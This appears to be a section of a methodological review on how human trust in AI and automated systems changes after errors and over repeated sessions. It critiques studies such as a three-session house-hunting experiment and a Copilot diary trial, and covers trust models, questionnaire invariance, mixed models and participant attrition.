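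The timing of errors may matter less when people can decide how to use a machine's output. *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a laboratory study of early and late errors, found that timing no longer had a significant effect once users had more control over how they used an algorithm's predictions. An experiment in which participants must accept or reject each answer whole may therefore overstate how much timing matters for a programmer who can keep part of a suggested repair and rewrite the rest.

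### Slow recovery after a language model's error

Two ratings collected at the same moment can recover at different speeds after an error. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (2025), Martell, Baweja and Dreslin of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. After each answer, participants rated their overall trust in the model and the reliability of that answer. Trust dropped immediately and recovered far more slowly than perceived reliability. The recovery was logarithmic, with large gains at first and smaller ones later.

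Some of this gap is reasonable, because a correct fourth answer deserves a high reliability rating even if the third was wrong, while trust in the model should reflect its whole record. The slower recovery of trust therefore does not by itself show that people were holding a grudge, although some did express lasting distrust despite the model's later accuracy. A researcher who asked only about individual answers would have concluded that people soon forgot the error.

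Each participant also received one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered equally well with all three. Because everyone received an aid, the experiment can't show whether all three helped equally or none helped.

Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may do irrevocable damage. Their design cannot establish this. Every participant saw the error on the third question, so there was no late error for comparison, and the study ended 17 questions later, so it could not show where the curve would have levelled off. In the example of the 20 repairs, trust falls from 0.83 to 0.63 after the failure on repair 3, then climbs to 0.74 by repair 10 and 0.82 by repair 20. Data from only the first ten repairs would suggest lasting damage, even though trust recovers almost completely by the twentieth.

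### People the Beta model does not fit

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who monitored four simulated drones for 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. The drones' threat alerts were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. The model's predictions of trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a typical error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. Most people's trust changed a lot at first and then settled, as the model predicts. But some people's ratings swung widely throughout, and four people reported almost no trust from beginning to end. Guo and Yang call these two types oscillators and disbelievers.

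Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people who worked with a threat detector that was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time. Ninety-one followed the model, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators. The model's typical error was 0.24 for oscillators and about 0.06 for everyone else. It predicts disbelievers well because their ratings stay low, but only with extreme weights, which averaged 6.48 for failures and 0.43 for successes, a ratio of about 15 to 1.

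Among the 91 who followed the model, successes counted slightly more than failures, with average weights of 2.21 and 1.88. In the long-run formula, these weights give a trust of about 0.82 in a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, which is close to perfect calibration. The disbelievers' weights give about 0.21. Both figures are rough, because they rely on group averages and a reliability that Chung and Yang did not test. They still show that the 4-to-1 ratio in the programmer's case, which is there to illustrate the arithmetic, does not describe a typical person.

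An average recovery curve would hide these differences. If most of a sample recovers within ten trials and a fifth never trusts the machine, the average will show a partial recovery that few individuals experienced. The low-trust group, the disbelievers, checked the detector's advice on 78 per cent of trials, compared with 51 per cent for the main group. They did not detect threats significantly better, and their total scores were lower because they did worse at the tracking task they performed at the same time.

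### When the machine improves but trust does not

The Beta model assumes that the machine's ability stays constant and that users see at once whether each output was right. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when reliability changes. Over 300 trials, participants judged which of two colours dominated an image, helped by automated recommendations. The reliability of the recommendations rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for another. Trust fell in both groups. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the study, reports that trust in the improving system kept falling even after the system had become perfect.

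Suppose reliability rises in six steps of 50 trials each. With the programmer's starting values and weights, the model instead predicts that trust would fall to about 0.24 during the first step and then climb to 0.44 by the end.

The laboratory's explanation is that people soon stop paying attention to a poor system's advice. Participants also received no direct feedback on their performance, so they had little chance of noticing that the system had improved. The images may have made the improvement even harder to notice, since a person who misjudges a colour will mistake correct advice for an error. In a second experiment, trust did rise when reliability increased from 70 to 100 per cent. The problem may therefore be starting with a system that is no better than chance, rather than improvement itself.

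Two follow-up experiments with similar colour tasks gave different results again. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people answered before and after seeing the system's advice. Trust did not change significantly in either group, but people tended to switch to the system's answer more often as reliability rose and less often as it fell. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 participants saw the right answer after every trial. Trust again stayed level, and it was higher throughout in the group that had started with a reliable system.

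Trust was just as stable in the 2024 follow-up, which gave no trial-by-trial feedback, so Holland and Neyedli's suggestion that feedback stabilised trust is doubtful. Neither experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so it remains unclear why their results differed from the original study's. In all three studies, however, people who began with a system at 50 per cent did not report more trust as it improved. A supplier who tests a much better coding assistant only on new users could easily overestimate how much existing users will trust it.

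### Spacing errors and ratings

The number of correct outputs after an error should depend on how much people trusted the machine beforehand. In the Beta model, the number needed to restore trust to a previous level, t, is:

successes needed = (failure weight ÷ success weight) × t ÷ (1 − t)

If an error weighs four times as much as a success, a person whose trust starts at 0.80 needs 16 successes to return to that level, one who starts at 0.90 needs 36, and one who starts at 0.95 needs 76. A late error may therefore lower trust less but take longer to undo completely, because trust was higher when it occurred. Researchers rarely know the weights in advance, but they can estimate them from a pilot study with ratings after every trial. If a session has room for only ten outputs after the error, the report should say that trust had not recovered after ten outputs, not that the damage was lasting.

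Trust ratings should be close together just after an error and further apart later, because recovery slows down. A researcher could ask for a rating just before the error, just after it, and again after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 correct outputs. Asking more often brings limited gains. The typical prediction error of Guo and Yang's model was 0.085 with a new trust rating every 25 trials, 0.072 with one every 10 and 0.059 with one every 2. Moving from every 10 trials to every 2 required five times as many ratings and reduced the error by little more than a hundredth of the scale.

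To compare early and late errors, a researcher needs to follow both groups for the same number of outputs after the error. Suppose programmers review 58 short repairs, and the assistant fails on repair 6 for one group, on repair 26 for another and never for a third. The schedule above requires ratings after repairs 5, 6, 8, 10, 14, 22 and 38 for the early group and after repairs 25, 26, 28, 30, 34, 42 and 58 for the late group. Everyone should answer at all 14 points, so that the timing of the questions does not reveal the error. The researcher can then compare the groups both at equal distances from the failure and after the same total number of repairs.

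The group without a failure is necessary because trust also changes when nothing goes wrong. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, an experiment with an industrial robot, trust rose most consistently in the condition without errors. Trust that returns to its old level after an error may therefore still be lower than it would have been without the error. In a related experiment, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after an error-free block and rose after the block with the failure. Without an error-free group, nobody could tell whether the failure contributed to the rise.

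Each error should also appear early for some participants and late for others. If the early error is always a wrong tax calculation and the late one a misspelt label, the experiment compares two kinds of error as well as two positions. The researcher should also record whether the participant's own final answer was right, since Yang and colleagues found that this changes how much trust drops.

A second error complicates recovery from the first. If the programmer's assistant fails again after five good repairs, trust drops from 0.68 to 0.57, about half the 23-point drop after the first failure. The second drop is smaller because trust was already lower and the programmer had more experience to set against one failure. The weights have not changed, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the programmer had become more forgiving or that an apology after the first failure had worked. To study a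 second error, a researcher needs a comparison group that has had the same number of outputs but only one failure, at the later position.

In a study of calibration, the machine should keep making errors after the first scripted one, at the rate users would encounter in practice, and the session should last long enough for ratings to level off. The researcher can then compare participants' estimates of the machine's accuracy with its actual accuracy.

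## Bringing the same people back over days or weeks

The few experiments that bring the same people back on separate days are mostly either short or very small.

### Three sessions of house-hunting

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second chance for a first impression?*, had 201 people find homes for fictional newcomers to Delft in three online sessions, two days apart. Each session had two searches. Each search showed 12 houses, only one of which met all the requirements, such as a maximum rent or a nearby supermarket. Participants could go through the houses themselves or click a button for a suggestion from an "intelligent system". They could then submit the suggested house at once or check its details first. They earned 25p for each right answer.

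In each session, the system's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. This made eight possible sequences over three sessions, and the researchers randomly assigned 24 to 26 people to each. Participants filled in the 12-item trust scale by Jian and colleagues at the end of every session.

Trust fell significantly whenever a bad session followed a good one. The group with three good sessions had higher average trust than any group with two. However, average trust across all participants hardly changed from one session to the next, because half the groups received good advice each time. The overall average therefore does not show the effect of the errors.

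The trust analysis left out 26 people who never asked for a suggestion. This should not bias the comparison, because people who never saw the advice could not have reacted to its quality. But the degrees of freedom in the main test correspond to 154 people, so another 21 are missing from it. That leaves about 19 people in each of the eight groups, which is few for comparing them.

### Why a good first session beat a good last one

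People whose only good session was the first reported higher trust than people whose only good session was the last (p = 0.013). Of the groups with one good session, only the group that had it first reported significantly more trust than the group with none. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that a good first impression does more for trust than correct advice later, and that without one, later attempts to recover trust can be futile.

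These comparisons used each person's average over all three sessions, not their final rating. Suppose trust starts at 4 on the seven-point scale, moves halfway towards 6 after a good session and halfway towards 2 after a bad one.

| Order of sessions | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Bad, bad, good | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
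| Good, good, bad | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Bad, good, good | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 4.25 |

In this example, first impressions have no special weight. A good first session still produces a higher average rating than a good last session, because it raises all three ratings and a good last session raises only one. But people whose good session came first give a final rating 1.5 points lower than people whose good session came last. The experiment's result is therefore good evidence that the effect of one session carries over to the next, but weak evidence that people form a lasting judgement on the first day.

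The example also predicts a higher average for "good, good, bad" than for "bad, good, good". The experiment found no significant differences among the three groups with two good sessions, but with groups of this size it could easily have missed a gap of half a point.

Trust also recovered in the group that had one bad session followed by two good ones, rising significantly after the second session and again after the third. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants may have forgiven the early mistakes because they believed the system was learning. That is possible, but trust also keeps rising in the example above, which involves no belief about learning, because a second good session adds to the effect of the first.

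This group first rated its trust after the bad session, so there is no earlier rating to compare its recovery with. The "good, bad, good" sequence is closer to the usual error experiment. That group's trust fell after the bad session, and its final rating was slightly, but not significantly, lower than its first.

Trust rose among the house-hunters, but it fell in the experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues even as the system improved from 50 to 100 per cent reliability. One likely reason is that the house-hunters, unlike the people judging colours, could check a suggestion against a list of requirements.

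### What people did with the advice

Among people who opened a suggestion, 62 per cent submitted it when it was right and 15 per cent when it was wrong, which gives a discrimination of 0.47. Nobody estimated the system's reliability, so these rates are weak evidence about calibration. People could find out whether a house fitted by reading its details, so the rates mainly reflect whether they checked.

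The 62 per cent probably also understates how often people ended up with the recommended house. Participants found the correct house in 92 per cent of searches in the third session, so some of those who opened correct advice without submitting it must have gone back to the list and submitted the same house from there.

Averaging the published rates for each group shows how discrimination changed over the sessions.

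| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice submitted after opening | 51% | 59% | 75% |
| Wrong advice submitted after opening | 11% | 23% | 11% |
| Discrimination | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

By the last session, people were using the advice much more selectively, although average trust had not changed. They had probably become better at the task itself, since their success rate rose from 78 per cent in the first session to 92 per cent in the third.

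The increase in accepted wrong advice in session 2 came almost entirely from people who had started with a good session. They submitted about 37 per cent of the wrong suggestions they opened, compared with 9 per cent among people who had started with a bad session. For right suggestions, the two figures were nearly equal, at 60 and 58 per cent. A good first session therefore made people more likely to accept wrong advice, but not noticeably more likely to accept right advice.

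This pattern needs testing in a new sample. The rates cover only people who chose to open the advice, and those who still opened it after a bad session may have been unusually careful. The pattern had also disappeared by the third session, when people who had seen two good sessions submitted only 11 per cent of wrong suggestions.

The first search of each session is a cleaner measure, because people decide whether to open the advice before they have seen any that day. Two days after a good first session, 73 per cent opened it, compared with 59 per cent after a bad one. But the groups already differed by chance on the first search of the first session, before anyone had seen a suggestion, when the figures were 72 and 66 per cent. The first session could therefore account for about 9 of the 14 percentage points, and with around 100 people in each group, even that could be chance. If use had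 been recorded only from the second session onwards, the whole gap would have looked like an effect of the system's accuracy.

### Two weeks of planning and three weeks with a robot

Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes an experiment in which people planned deliveries with an AI system in four sessions over two weeks. Kahr varied how well the system performed, how it was described to participants and how uncertain the task was. From this experiment, three others and interviews with logistics professionals, Kahr concludes that trust and reliance change differently over time. Certain early experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so that they rely on a system too much or too little for a while after its performance changes. The house-hunters who accepted more wrong advice after a good first session would fit that description.

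Kahr also found that people became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, and warned that the resulting recovery of trust may not always be appropriate. Some tolerance is reasonable after a long run of good results, but it can delay a user's reaction when a machine becomes worse. To tell sensible tolerance from complacency, a researcher can lower the machine's reliability in a late session and count how many errors occur before people change their behaviour.

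Zafari and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, followed 171 people for seven days as they studied texts and took quizzes with a system that recommended material. Participants who received a faulty recommendation treated it as a violation of trust. The result extends the basic finding of single-session experiments to a week of use, although the researchers still provided the system and the task.

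In *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues used a more realistic setting but had only six participants. Twice a week for three weeks, the participants visited a house fitted out for robot research, where a humanoid robot served drinks, made restaurant bookings and played games with them. On one day it told a visitor personal information about the participant and apparently left the gas on. Three people experienced these errors on the first day and three on the last. At the end of the final visit, an alarm sounded, the robot reported a fire in the garage, and participants chose how to deal with it.

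In the late-error group, two people let the robot handle the fire and one chose to tackle it together with the robot. In the early-error group, one preferred to fight the fire alone and two preferred to call the fire brigade. Rossi and colleagues infer that early errors affect people more. The late-error group relied on the robot more even though they had seen its worst mistakes that same day, while the early-error group had since gone five visits without any.

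However, even a perfect split between two groups of three would occur by chance one time in ten. Calling the fire brigade is a sensible response to a fire, however much someone trusts a household robot. The questionnaire also conflicts with the choice, since the people who called the fire brigade rated the robot's reliability at 6.17 out of 7 on average, while those who trusted the robot with the fire rated it at 4.17. Two participants, one from each group, said that the robot had made no errors, but they may just have been polite because the robot itself had asked them.

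These experiments confirm that errors lower trust and good performance can raise it again when encounters are days apart. They do not settle whether early errors are worse than late ones. In single sessions, Ebinger and colleagues found no significant difference, and the earlier experiment by Kahr and colleagues found a difference in reliance but not in trust. Tolmeijer's result depends on averaging, and Rossi's comes from six people.

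None of these experiments tested whether an apology still has an effect days later. Tolmeijer and colleagues measured trust only at the end of each session, after participants had received new advice, so their ratings cannot show what happened to trust in the two days between sessions.

### Planning the sessions

A study of recovery needs at least four sessions: one before the error, one containing it, one soon afterwards and one much later. For the coding assistant, programmers could review ten repairs on each of days 1, 3, 4, 8 and 15, with the error on day 3. Researchers would randomly assign them to see no scripted error, an error alone, or an error followed by an apology. The group without the scripted error should also attend every session and review the same number of repairs.

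Participants should rate their trust at the start of each session, before seeing that day's first repair, and again at the end. If the apology group finishes day 3 at 5.5, the group without an apology finishes at 4.8, and both start day 4 at 5.1, then the benefit of the apology lasted less than a day. A rating at the end of day 4 would show this less clearly, because ten more repairs would have affected it.

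Time and experience usually increase together in these designs, so someone whose trust has recovered after five days has also seen many more good repairs. To separate the two, a researcher could have one group review the next 30 repairs on the afternoon of the error and another review them over two weeks, then test both groups on day 15. If trust depends only on the number of successes, both groups should finish at the same level.

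Each session should also include some work without the machine. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items in three sessions over four weeks. Each time, they rated an item before and after discussing it with an AI system, then rated new items alone. This separates the immediate help people get from any skill they keep. De Jong notes that AI support can improve performance while making people worse at judging their own accuracy, which trust and reliance scores may not reveal. If programmers begin to accept more faulty repairs, a few unaided tests would help show whether they trust the assistant more or have become worse at finding faults.

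Practical arrangements affect both who stays and how the data can be interpreted. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, first asked people to confirm that they could attend sessions of 20 to 35 minutes on five consecutive days, and paid a $4 bonus for finishing all five. Each session opened at noon and closed at ten the next morning. The long window is convenient for participants, but it means that consecutive "daily" sessions could be from 2 to 46 hours apart, so researchers should record the actual interval.

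Tolmeijer and colleagues paid participants £7.50 an hour, plus a £1 bonus for returning. Return payments keep people in the study who might otherwise leave, but they can also keep people using a machine that they would abandon at work. Researchers can avoid this by paying for attendance and letting participants stop using the machine. In the housing study, people were paid even if they did every search by hand, so the study could record a decline in use that compulsory use would have hidden. Among those who got bad advice in all three sessions, the share who opened it fell from 54 per cent on the first search to 29 per cent on the last.

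### Whether the scale still means the same thing

A change in a questionnaire score reflects a change in trust only if the questions measure trust the same way at each session, a property called measurement invariance. This can fail with the scale by Jian and colleagues because one of its 12 items is "I am familiar with the system." If someone moves from 2 to 6 on that item over several sessions and answers the others the same way, their average trust score rises by a third of a point simply because they have used the system. Comparison with a no-error group removes this gain only if both groups become equally familiar with the system, but people who avoid a machine after an error may become less familiar with it.

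The structure of trust may also change with experience. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, started from Lee and See's division of trust into beliefs about a system's performance, workings and purpose. Answers fell into those three groups among people who had used a system, but into only two among people who had just read about one. The two sets of answers came from different people rating different products, such as a phone's navigation and a self-driving car not yet on sale, so it is unclear whether experience caused the difference. If it did, total scores from before and after use would not measure quite the same attitude.

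The usual test treats each answer as follows:

answer = item's starting point + item's weight × trust + noise

An item's weight is how strongly answers to it change with trust, and its starting point is the answer expected from someone at a fixed reference level of trust. The researcher checks that the same items group together at each session, then that their weights are equal across sessions, and then that their starting points are equal. Each check compares a model that lets the values differ between sessions with one that forces them to match. If the second model fits much worse, the scale has changed. Comparing average trust across sessions requires both equal weights and equal starting points. The familiarity item would probably fail the starting-point check, because people's answers to it rise even when their trust does not.

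This test needs far more people than the 20 or so in each of Tolmeijer's groups, so researchers with small groups would have to pool them or use data from a larger study. If they can't do either, they can report items separately and drop any that clearly measure something else. An estimate of how many of the next 100 repairs will work is less affected by the problem, because its units stay the same.

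Researchers should at least keep the questionnaire the same across sessions. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a guide to measuring trust, recommends keeping the original wording and answer scales and stating exactly which system the questions are about. A long questionnaire is also a problem when people answer it ten times. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) produced a three-item version of the Jian scale for repeated use and found that it predicted people's intention to rely on AI recommendations in much the same way as the full scale. They also found that the full scale's items form two groups, broadly trust and distrust, with wariness belonging partly to each. These results support the short scale as a measure of trust, but a researcher still has to check that it measures trust the same way from the first session to the last.

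### A model for change after the error

Ten ratings from one programmer are not as informative as single ratings from ten programmers, because some people give high scores to everything. A mixed model allows for this by giving each person their own usual level. For the experiment with no error message, a simple version is:

trust = session average + personal difference + d × E + g × E × days + noise

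The session average is the average rating at that point in the group that did not see the error. The personal difference is how far a person's ratings usually are above or below that average. E is 1 for ratings after a person sees the error and 0 for all others. Days is the time since the error, in days.

The value d is the immediate change in trust due to the error, and g is the recovery per day. If d is −1.0 and g is 0.1, the error lowers trust by one point, and 0.3 points of that loss remain after a week and none after ten days. To test an apology, the researcher adds a second pair of terms for the group that received one. The apology might reduce the initial drop, speed up the recovery, or do neither.

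A straight line is convenient but soon becomes implausible. In the example, it predicts that by day 15 of the study, 12 days after the error, people who saw the error will trust the assistant 0.2 points more than people who did not. Trust also tends to recover quickly at first and slowly later. With only a few sessions after the error, it is safer to estimate the gap between the two groups separately for each session. If there are enough ratings per person, the model can also let the drop and the recovery vary between individuals.

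Researchers cannot control every influence on trust. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a study that asked Americans about their favourite AI assistant six times, about two months apart. Ehrhardt's models separate each person's average from their changes around it. For example, someone who rates an assistant's usefulness at 6, 6 and 3 has an average of 5 and deviations of +1, +1 and −2. The averages can show whether people who find their assistant more useful also trust it more. The deviations show whether the same person trusts it less after finding it less useful than usual, which is closer to measuring the effect of an error. However, a bad experience could lower ratings of both usefulness and trust at once, so this method does not replace random assignment.

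*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* used ten predictors, many of them types of delayed feedback, to forecast the trust ratings of 53 people who did a visual search task over several weeks. Such a model may help anticipate when a user's trust will fall, but an accurate forecast does not show how much of the fall one error caused.

### When participants leave

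Attrition can raise the average trust rating even when no participant's trust has increased. Suppose that 80 users rate their trust at 5 and 20 rate it at 2, for an average of 4.4. If those 20 leave before the next session and everyone else answers as before, the average rises to 5.0. A chart of session averages would make it look as if trust had recovered.

The mixed model handles this case well because it keeps the first ratings of the people who left and finds no change among those who stayed. An analysis of only the people who completed every session would also find no change, but it would put trust at 5.0 throughout and leave out the unhappy fifth of the sample.

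Dropout is harder to correct for when trust falls between sessions. Suppose all 100 users rate their trust at 5 on Monday. On Tuesday, 20 of them discover that the assistant said a repair had worked when it hadn't. Their trust drops to 2, and they never return. Average trust across all 100 users is now 4.4, but every recorded rating is a 5. No statistical model can recover the loss from those ratings alone, because the people who left gave the same ratings as those who stayed.

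Researchers can still show how much the missing answers might matter. If the 20 absent users could have given any rating from 1 to 7, the true average at the second session lies between 4.2 and 5.4. Attrition cannot overturn a conclusion that holds across that whole range. If the conclusion holds for only part of the range, a short paid exit questionnaire may narrow it. The questionnaire needs only one question about trust and one about why the user left, since leaving for a new job has different implications for trust than leaving because the system ruined a payroll.

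Equal dropout between groups is reassuring, but it does not rule out bias. *Tailored to you* found no significant difference in attrition between its conditions (p = 0.22). *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also found no significant difference, with dropout of 15.7 per cent among people who talked to an AI system in 12 sessions over three weeks and 10 per cent in a control group that only answered surveys at the start and end. These tests only compare how many people left. If ten people leave an error group because they no longer trust the machine, and ten leave an equally large control group because they are busy, the dropout rates are identical but the comparison is still biased. Researchers should also compare the last trust ratings of those who left each group.

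Retention varies a great deal, as the studies in this table show.

| Study | Schedule | Share who finished | Recruits needed for 200 finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | 5 sessions in 5 days | 90% | 222 |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, AI groups | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | 84% | 238 |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | 3 sessions, 2 days apart | 80% | about 250 |
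| *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* | 3 sessions in 4 weeks | 73% | 273 |
| Ehrhardt | 6 surveys, about 2 months apart | 43% | 465 |

The study with 12 sessions kept more people than either study with three, so the number of sessions does not explain the differences in retention. Longer gaps may increase dropout, but the studies also differed in payment, tasks and recruitment. In Tolmeijer's study, most of the dropout came before the second session, for which 83 per cent of the 255 starters returned. Of those, 96 per cent returned for the third. A researcher could therefore run a first session with no error and randomly assign people only when they return for the second. Anyone who leaves before then reduces the sample without unbalancing the groups.

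Poor-quality answers reduce the sample further. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* began with 105 people, lost 28, and excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. At that rate, a study would need about 314 recruits to end up with 200 usable participants.

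## Following people who use the system in their own work

People who use a system in their own work can respond to its errors by checking its output more, working around it or no longer using it. Researchers who observe these responses give up control over the errors and often cannot tell which outputs were wrong.

### Three weeks with a coding assistant

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They invited 10,000 randomly chosen engineers at a large software company, and 228 eligible people agreed to take part. Engineers with little or no experience of Copilot either used it for three weeks or went without AI coding tools. A third group, made up of existing users, carried on as before. The final analysis covered 106 people: 35 new users, 29 in the control group and 42 existing users.

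Before and after the three weeks, participants rated their agreement with statements about AI coding tools. The table shows the averages for new users.

| Statement | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like using AI coding tools | 2.72 | 3.61 | +0.89 | below 0.0001 |
| AI coding tools are useful | 2.93 | 3.51 | +0.58 | 0.001 |
| AI coding tools generate correct code | 2.71 | 3.00 | +0.29 | 0.051 |

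Ratings of trust in the tools did not change significantly. The p-values for 35 people imply standardised effect sizes (the average change divided by the spread of individual changes) of at least 0.75 for liking, about 0.6 for usefulness and about 0.35 for correct code. The result for correct code is compatible with a true change of anywhere from zero to nearly 0.6 points, and the upper end would match the rise in usefulness. Liking therefore clearly rose, but it is unclear whether trust rose or stayed the same.

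Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so some participants may have wanted to be kind about the product. But that would probably have raised the trust ratings too, so it does not easily explain why participants came to like the product more without trusting it more.

Average liking rose over the three weeks without a clear rise in trust, but people who trusted the tools more still tended to be more satisfied. Satisfaction with Copilot correlated at 0.69 with finding AI tools likeable and useful, and at 0.61 with finding them trustworthy. Butler and colleagues conclude that usefulness predicts satisfaction better than trustworthiness does, but with so few people, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

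Similarly, in the opening survey, 86 per cent of engineers with experience of Copilot considered AI coding tools useful, compared with 44 per cent of the others, but only about 20 per cent of each group trusted the code. However, engineers who found the tool useless may have stopped using it early, which would make the experienced group look more enthusiastic.

### What the control group could and could not show

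Average agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose from 4.22 to 4.46 among new users and from 4.23 to 4.46 in the control group over the same three weeks. Without a control group, the new users' increase would have looked like an effect of Copilot. The published tests compare each group with itself, before and after. Comparing the changes in the two groups would have tested more directly whether Copilot caused the rise in liking.

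It was also hard to control who used the tool. About a quarter of the control group tried generative AI, and about a quarter of the people assigned to Copilot never used it. The researchers left these people out of the final analysis, which weakens the random assignment, since those who never used Copilot may have been the most sceptical. The researchers had balanced the groups by gender at the start, but women made up 10 of the 35 remaining new users and only 3 of the 29 controls.

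A better approach is to keep everyone in their assigned group and then adjust for the difference in use:

effect of use = difference between assigned groups ÷ difference in the share who used the tool

If 75 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other used Copilot, the difference in use is 0.50. A gap of 0.3 points in average liking between the full groups, divided by 0.50, would then mean an effect of about 0.6 points for people who used Copilot because the researchers asked them to. This assumes that the assignment affected liking only by changing who used Copilot.

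### Why flat trust does not show calibration

Butler and colleagues welcome the combination of rising enjoyment and unchanged trust because it suggests that developers enjoy the tool but still see the need to check its code. This may be true, but the ratings cannot confirm it. The company's codebase has more than a billion lines, some in files 35 years old, and a tool that does well on simple programs might do badly there. A neutral rating might reflect too much trust if only a third of the tool's suggestions were right, or too little if 95 per cent were.

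The researchers collected 1,235 diary entries in which participants described their work and how helpful AI had been. These entries included errors that engineers noticed. One person wrote that some suggestions "led me down the wrong path" but still valued the new way of thinking they offered. One of the participants' main concerns was code that looks correct but isn't. Participants couldn't report that kind of error in a diary until someone discovered it. The company's automatic records covered code changes, pull requests and working time, none of which shows whether a suggestion was right.

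Many participants also had few chances to learn how reliable Copilot was. New and existing users reported using AI in only 56 per cent of their diary entries. When they hadn't used it, they had often spent the day in meetings or on other work that involved no coding. A laboratory experiment would have given everyone the same number of suggestions but would not have shown how little coding some engineers do.

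### Six months of growing use

A small study at a German university suggests that people can also use AI more without finding it correspondingly more reliable. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at Deggendorf Institute of Technology in three waves over about six months.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
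| People | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Perceived data safety (1 to 8) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Between the second and third waves, daily use rose by 32 percentage points while perceived reliability barely changed. Perceived data safety fell throughout, so a single question about trust in AI might have combined two opposite trends.

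However, some people left the sample between waves and others joined, so the rise in daily use may partly reflect changes in who answered the survey. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests and describe their results as exploratory.

Unlike the Copilot trial, the study included questions with known answers. Participants worked on four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation with several constraints. They said whether they would consult ChatGPT, and those who used it said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The share of correct answers fell from 95 per cent on the easiest problem to 48 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest, the reported gap between belief and performance was 34.6 percentage points, which implies that about 82 per cent believed their solution was correct.

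The two percentages may describe different people, so the gap between them may not show severe overconfidence. Only participants who used ChatGPT rated their confidence, while the accuracy figure seems to cover everyone who submitted an answer. If those who worked alone did worse, the gap would exaggerate the overconfidence of ChatGPT users. Each problem also had only about 20 answers, so one more mistake would lower accuracy by about 5 points.

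Participants were less confident that they could prove an answer than that it was correct. This suggests that at least some of them knew they were accepting solutions they could not check. The distinction is useful for other field studies because a programmer who says "this is probably right, but I can't verify it" needs different help from one who sees no risk. But the known answers came from test problems in a 10-to-15-minute questionnaire, so the study did not establish how often AI was right in the participants' own work.

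### A week of predicted and actual earnings

Drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash learn each day what they earned, so they can compare their earnings with a prediction. For *Missing Pieces* (2024), Chen, Sadeh and colleagues recruited 51 drivers in four US cities to try a tool that recommended which hours to work and estimated their earnings. On each of seven days, drivers reported their trust in the tool, whether their earnings had roughly matched its estimate, and whether they would rely on it more, less or about the same the next day.

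Average trust was 3.6 on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues report that it rose by 0.13 points a day and that perceived accuracy mattered less as the week went on. Their statistical model gives a more specific result:

daily change in trust = 0.130 − 0.121 × (1 if the estimate matched earnings, 0 if it did not)

When drivers said the estimate had matched, trust rose by only about 0.01 points a day. Nearly all of the upward trend came from ratings on days when they said it had not.

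One explanation for the rise in trust is that drivers learned to accept misses as normal. Another is that the question counted earnings above the estimate as misses. A driver who earned $200 after an estimate of $150 received an inaccurate prediction but might still feel good about the tool. One driver said he was "always over the average" and treated that figure as a minimum. The rise in trust may therefore partly reflect satisfaction with the money. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask drivers whether their earnings were above, below or close to the estimate, and record the actual difference.

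Chen and colleagues also report that reliance weakened over the week, although their discussion says at one point that it increased. Their reliance score was 1 for drivers who planned to rely on the tool more the next day, 0 for no change, and −1 for those who planned to rely on it less or did not complete the next day's activities. For days when the estimate had missed, their model gives:

daily change in reliance score = −0.220 + 0.058 × trust

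The figure of −0.220 applies to a driver with a trust score of zero, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. For a driver with average trust, the reliance score changes by only about −0.01 a day. The reliance score measures a planned change in reliance, so a score of zero every day means steady use. The data give little reason to think that a typical driver was giving up on the tool.

### A result that changed between versions

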